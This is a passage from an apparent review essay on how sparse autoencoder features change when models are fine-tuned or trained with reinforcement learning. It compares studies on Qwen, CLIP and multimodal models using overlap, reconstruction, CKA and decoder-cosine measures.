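The Jaccard overlap, $J$, fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. The paper calls this 28% turnover, but that is a share of all the features that appear in either set. If each set has 32 features, they share $64J/(1+J) \approx 27$, so about five of the 32 changed.

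The share of variance that the dictionary fails to explain rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. Du and colleagues also measured how much each feature's average activation changed over the run, using a separate dictionary for each layer. The largest change was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. But elsewhere the paper lists changes of up to 0.81 for single features at layer 27, so the trend across layers is more reliable than the sizes of the changes.

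About ten features account for most of the change. Those that became more active fire on arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between reasoning steps, while those that became less active fire on connecting text and on the objects and units in a problem.

Du and colleagues then added the decoder directions of the amplified features to the starting model's activations. At the best of four strengths, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 18% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format rose from 28% to 33%, an increase within the margin of error. These directions therefore already worked in the starting model, mainly for formatting. By contrast, directions from step 1,000 of pretraining were useless in the finished model.

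### What the fixed dictionary could miss

The dictionary misses about half of the variance from the start, so it may miss new features too. Suppose reinforcement learning adds features that the dictionary can't represent at all, with a variance of $v$ times the original total. If nothing else changes, the rise to 0.539 requires

$$\frac{0.521 + v}{1 + v} = 0.539, \qquad v \approx 0.039.$$

The 32 active features explain 0.479 of the variance, an average of about 0.015 each. The small rise would therefore allow for new features that together have as much variance as two or three average active ones.

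The dictionary was also trained on the later checkpoints, which helps it represent new features but makes a low reconstruction error less informative. If a feature rotated, the autoencoder could use one entry for the old direction and another for the new one, which would look like one feature weakening while another strengthened. Rotation probably explains little of the main result, because the amplified and suppressed features have different meanings.

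The comparison also covers only the last prompt token, but the model does most of its work on a maths problem while writing the answer. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it. They continued training for another 2,000 steps, which raised accuracy, counting answers in any format, from 30% to 41%. They don't give the feature overlap for this longer run, where new features would be more likely.

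### A dictionary that stopped working

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, found much larger changes in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They fine-tuned its image encoder to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained their autoencoder, which has 2,048 features with 16 active per image, only on the original model.

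They also tried two gentler methods. One averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. The other adds the squared distance between the original and new activations to the training loss as an L2 penalty. The table compares all three methods with the reinforcement-learning run.

| Training | Unexplained variance, before | Unexplained variance, after | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
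| Reinforcement learning, Qwen | 0.521 | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Standard fine-tuning, CLIP | 0.22 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Averaged weights, CLIP | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with L2 penalty, CLIP | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

At 1.28, the dictionary does worse than a constant guess. Morelli and colleagues describe the overlap of 0.19 as the loss of about 80% of the original concepts. They seem to measure overlap with the same ratio as Du and colleagues. If so, about five of the 16 features stay active on a typical image, and other features replace the remaining two thirds. A feature that stops firing on one image may still fire on others, so it hasn't necessarily disappeared from the model.

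Overlap can fall even when activations barely change. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the two strongest features, and three candidates have strengths of 5, 2.0 and 1.9. If the last two swap strengths, the autoencoder keeps the first and third features instead of the first and second, and the overlap drops to one third. This may be why the L2 penalty left the reconstruction almost intact but gave an overlap of only 0.67. The overlap after reinforcement learning was similar, at 0.716, so it is compatible with a very small change in the model.

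### Which difference between the studies matters?

The Qwen and CLIP studies differ in modality, objective, length of training and dictionary. With the L2 penalty, CLIP still learned to classify the same images and the original dictionary still worked, so neither images nor classification makes the collapse inevitable. The collapse depends on how far training moves the activations.

Standard fine-tuning could have moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning did, because it ran for many more steps. Ten passes through ImageNet in batches of 32 take about 400,000 steps, compared with 600 in the main reinforcement-learning run. However, the two kinds of steps aren't equivalent, and neither study reports how far the weights moved.

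The training objective probably matters too. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so it can improve by producing some of them more often. Du and colleagues tested a related model by always choosing the likeliest next token, and found 29 problems that it solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, used a toy model to work out which features new training should disturb. An activation is a sum of feature vectors $\phi_i$ with strengths $f_i$, and a readout vector $w$ turns it into a prediction $\hat{y}$ of the target $y$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, their result is equivalent to

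$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y} - y) f_i\right] w.$$

In a simplified network, training on new data moves a feature a lot if it often fires when the prediction is wrong in the same direction, and not at all if it never fires. Maths training should therefore disturb fewer features than learning to sort a million varied photographs into 1,000 classes. Unused features are less protected in real networks because features share weights, and weight decay can shrink even weights the new task doesn't use.

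Features can change when the training data changes, even if the objective stays the same. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* continued next-token training for five generations, each on text written by the previous one. Fixed dictionaries deteriorated more than in a control that trained on the same amount of real text. Adapting the dictionaries largely restored reconstruction. In Pythia-160M, however, classifiers that used all the features recovered while those that used only a few still performed worse, so the information was still present but had spread over more features.

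The same change can also look small or large depending on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and found that the cosine similarity between its activations before and after stayed at 0.96 or above. When Chopra encoded the same activations with a fixed dictionary, the cosine similarity between the feature activations fell to 0.557 at layer 22 on one task.

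A large component shared by both activations could produce such a gap. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), and the autoencoder treats the 10 as a constant offset. The raw cosine is 100/101, or 0.99, but the feature activations change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Even at a raw cosine of 0.96, two activations of equal length differ by a vector 28% as long as either one.

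### Rotation in multimodal models

Measuring how features rotate requires a dictionary whose feature directions can change. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that developers had extended to accept images. They initialized each new dictionary from one for the original language model, trained it on the text tokens of 50,000 image–question pairs, and measured the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new decoder directions.

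A study of PaliGemma 2 classified 96.4% of about 426,000 features as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new. No feature had moved to another position in the dictionary. But a warm start favours this result, because a feature that never fires during training keeps its initial decoder direction and counts as preserved whatever happened to it in the model. Nearly half of the features never activated in the study's test for responses to images.

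*Feature Lottery?* (2026) warns that decoder cosines can also stay near 1 when firing patterns are unrelated. It reports cosines of at least 0.984 between consecutive checkpoints in an experiment on Pythia-160M.

Batra and colleagues retrained their dictionaries for eight layers with a different seed and data order to check that the results were reproducible. Features with the same index in both runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and over 99.5% of features matched their same-index counterpart better than any other feature. This pattern requires both runs to start from the same dictionary, because separate random starts would order the features differently. The agreement therefore shows that both runs stayed close to their shared start, but leaves open whether independently initialized dictionaries would learn the same features from the data.

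The check suggests that some of the measured rotation is common to both runs rather than random. If two runs turn a feature away from its start in unrelated directions, its cosine between runs is the product of its two cosines with the start. In the main run, a quarter of the features had a cosine below 0.881 with the original dictionary, so if the rotations were unrelated, at least a quarter should also have fallen below 0.881 between runs. Only about 16% fell below even the higher threshold of 0.9. The comparison is approximate because the second run covers only eight of the 26 layers.

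The part of the change common to both runs could still come from the text instead of the model. Both runs moved from general text to short questions about pictures, which could rotate the dictionary's features even if the language model hadn't changed. Training another copy of the dictionary on the original model's activations for the same questions would separate the two causes.

Batra and colleagues also removed the directions of ten features for spatial relations. This lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 12.3 percentage points in the instruction-tuned model, but by only 3.2 in the version before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may have made the model rely more on directions it already had. Some of the difference arises because the ten features were selected for having the largest effects in the tuned model.

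### Does fine-tuning only rotate features?

Feature directions remained useful in both the starting model and the model trained with reinforcement learning, but some features fired more often and others less often. For example, Du and colleagues identified a set of arithmetic features that fade during an answer in the starting model but stay active throughout it after reinforcement learning. These results are closer to the opposite of the prediction that directions rotate while firing patterns survive, so that prediction doesn't hold as a general rule.

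For CLIP, the failed dictionary alone can't distinguish rotation from replacement. Morelli and colleagues also report *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which compares the geometry of two sets of activations. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the activations for the same images, with averages subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

CKA is 1 if $Y$ is a rotated copy of $X$, so it can help to separate the possibilities.

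| Effect of fine-tuning | Fixed dictionary | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The whole space rotates | Fails | 1 |
| Features rotate relative to one another | Fails | Below 1 |
| Some features become stronger | Mostly works | Below 1 |
| New features replace old ones | Fails | Below 1 |

Standard fine-tuning lowered CLIP's CKA to 0.40, so a rotation of the whole space can't be the full explanation. The drop doesn't show how many features disappeared. If ten independent features start out equally strong and one becomes five times as strong, CKA falls to 0.43 even though they all still fire on the same images. Strengthening alone shouldn't break the dictionary, so some features probably also rotated separately or were replaced by new ones.

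Masip and colleagues tested rotation more directly in a small vision transformer that learned five pairs of image classes one after another. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell, and the crosscoder decoder norms of the most important features for those pairs shrank. The researchers then built classifiers from the features' new directions, which should have restored accuracy if rotation was the main problem. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but only slightly for the others, so weakening seems to have mattered more than rotation. This was a small case study, and the researchers couldn't tell from the crosscoder's shared code whether the features also began to fire on different images.
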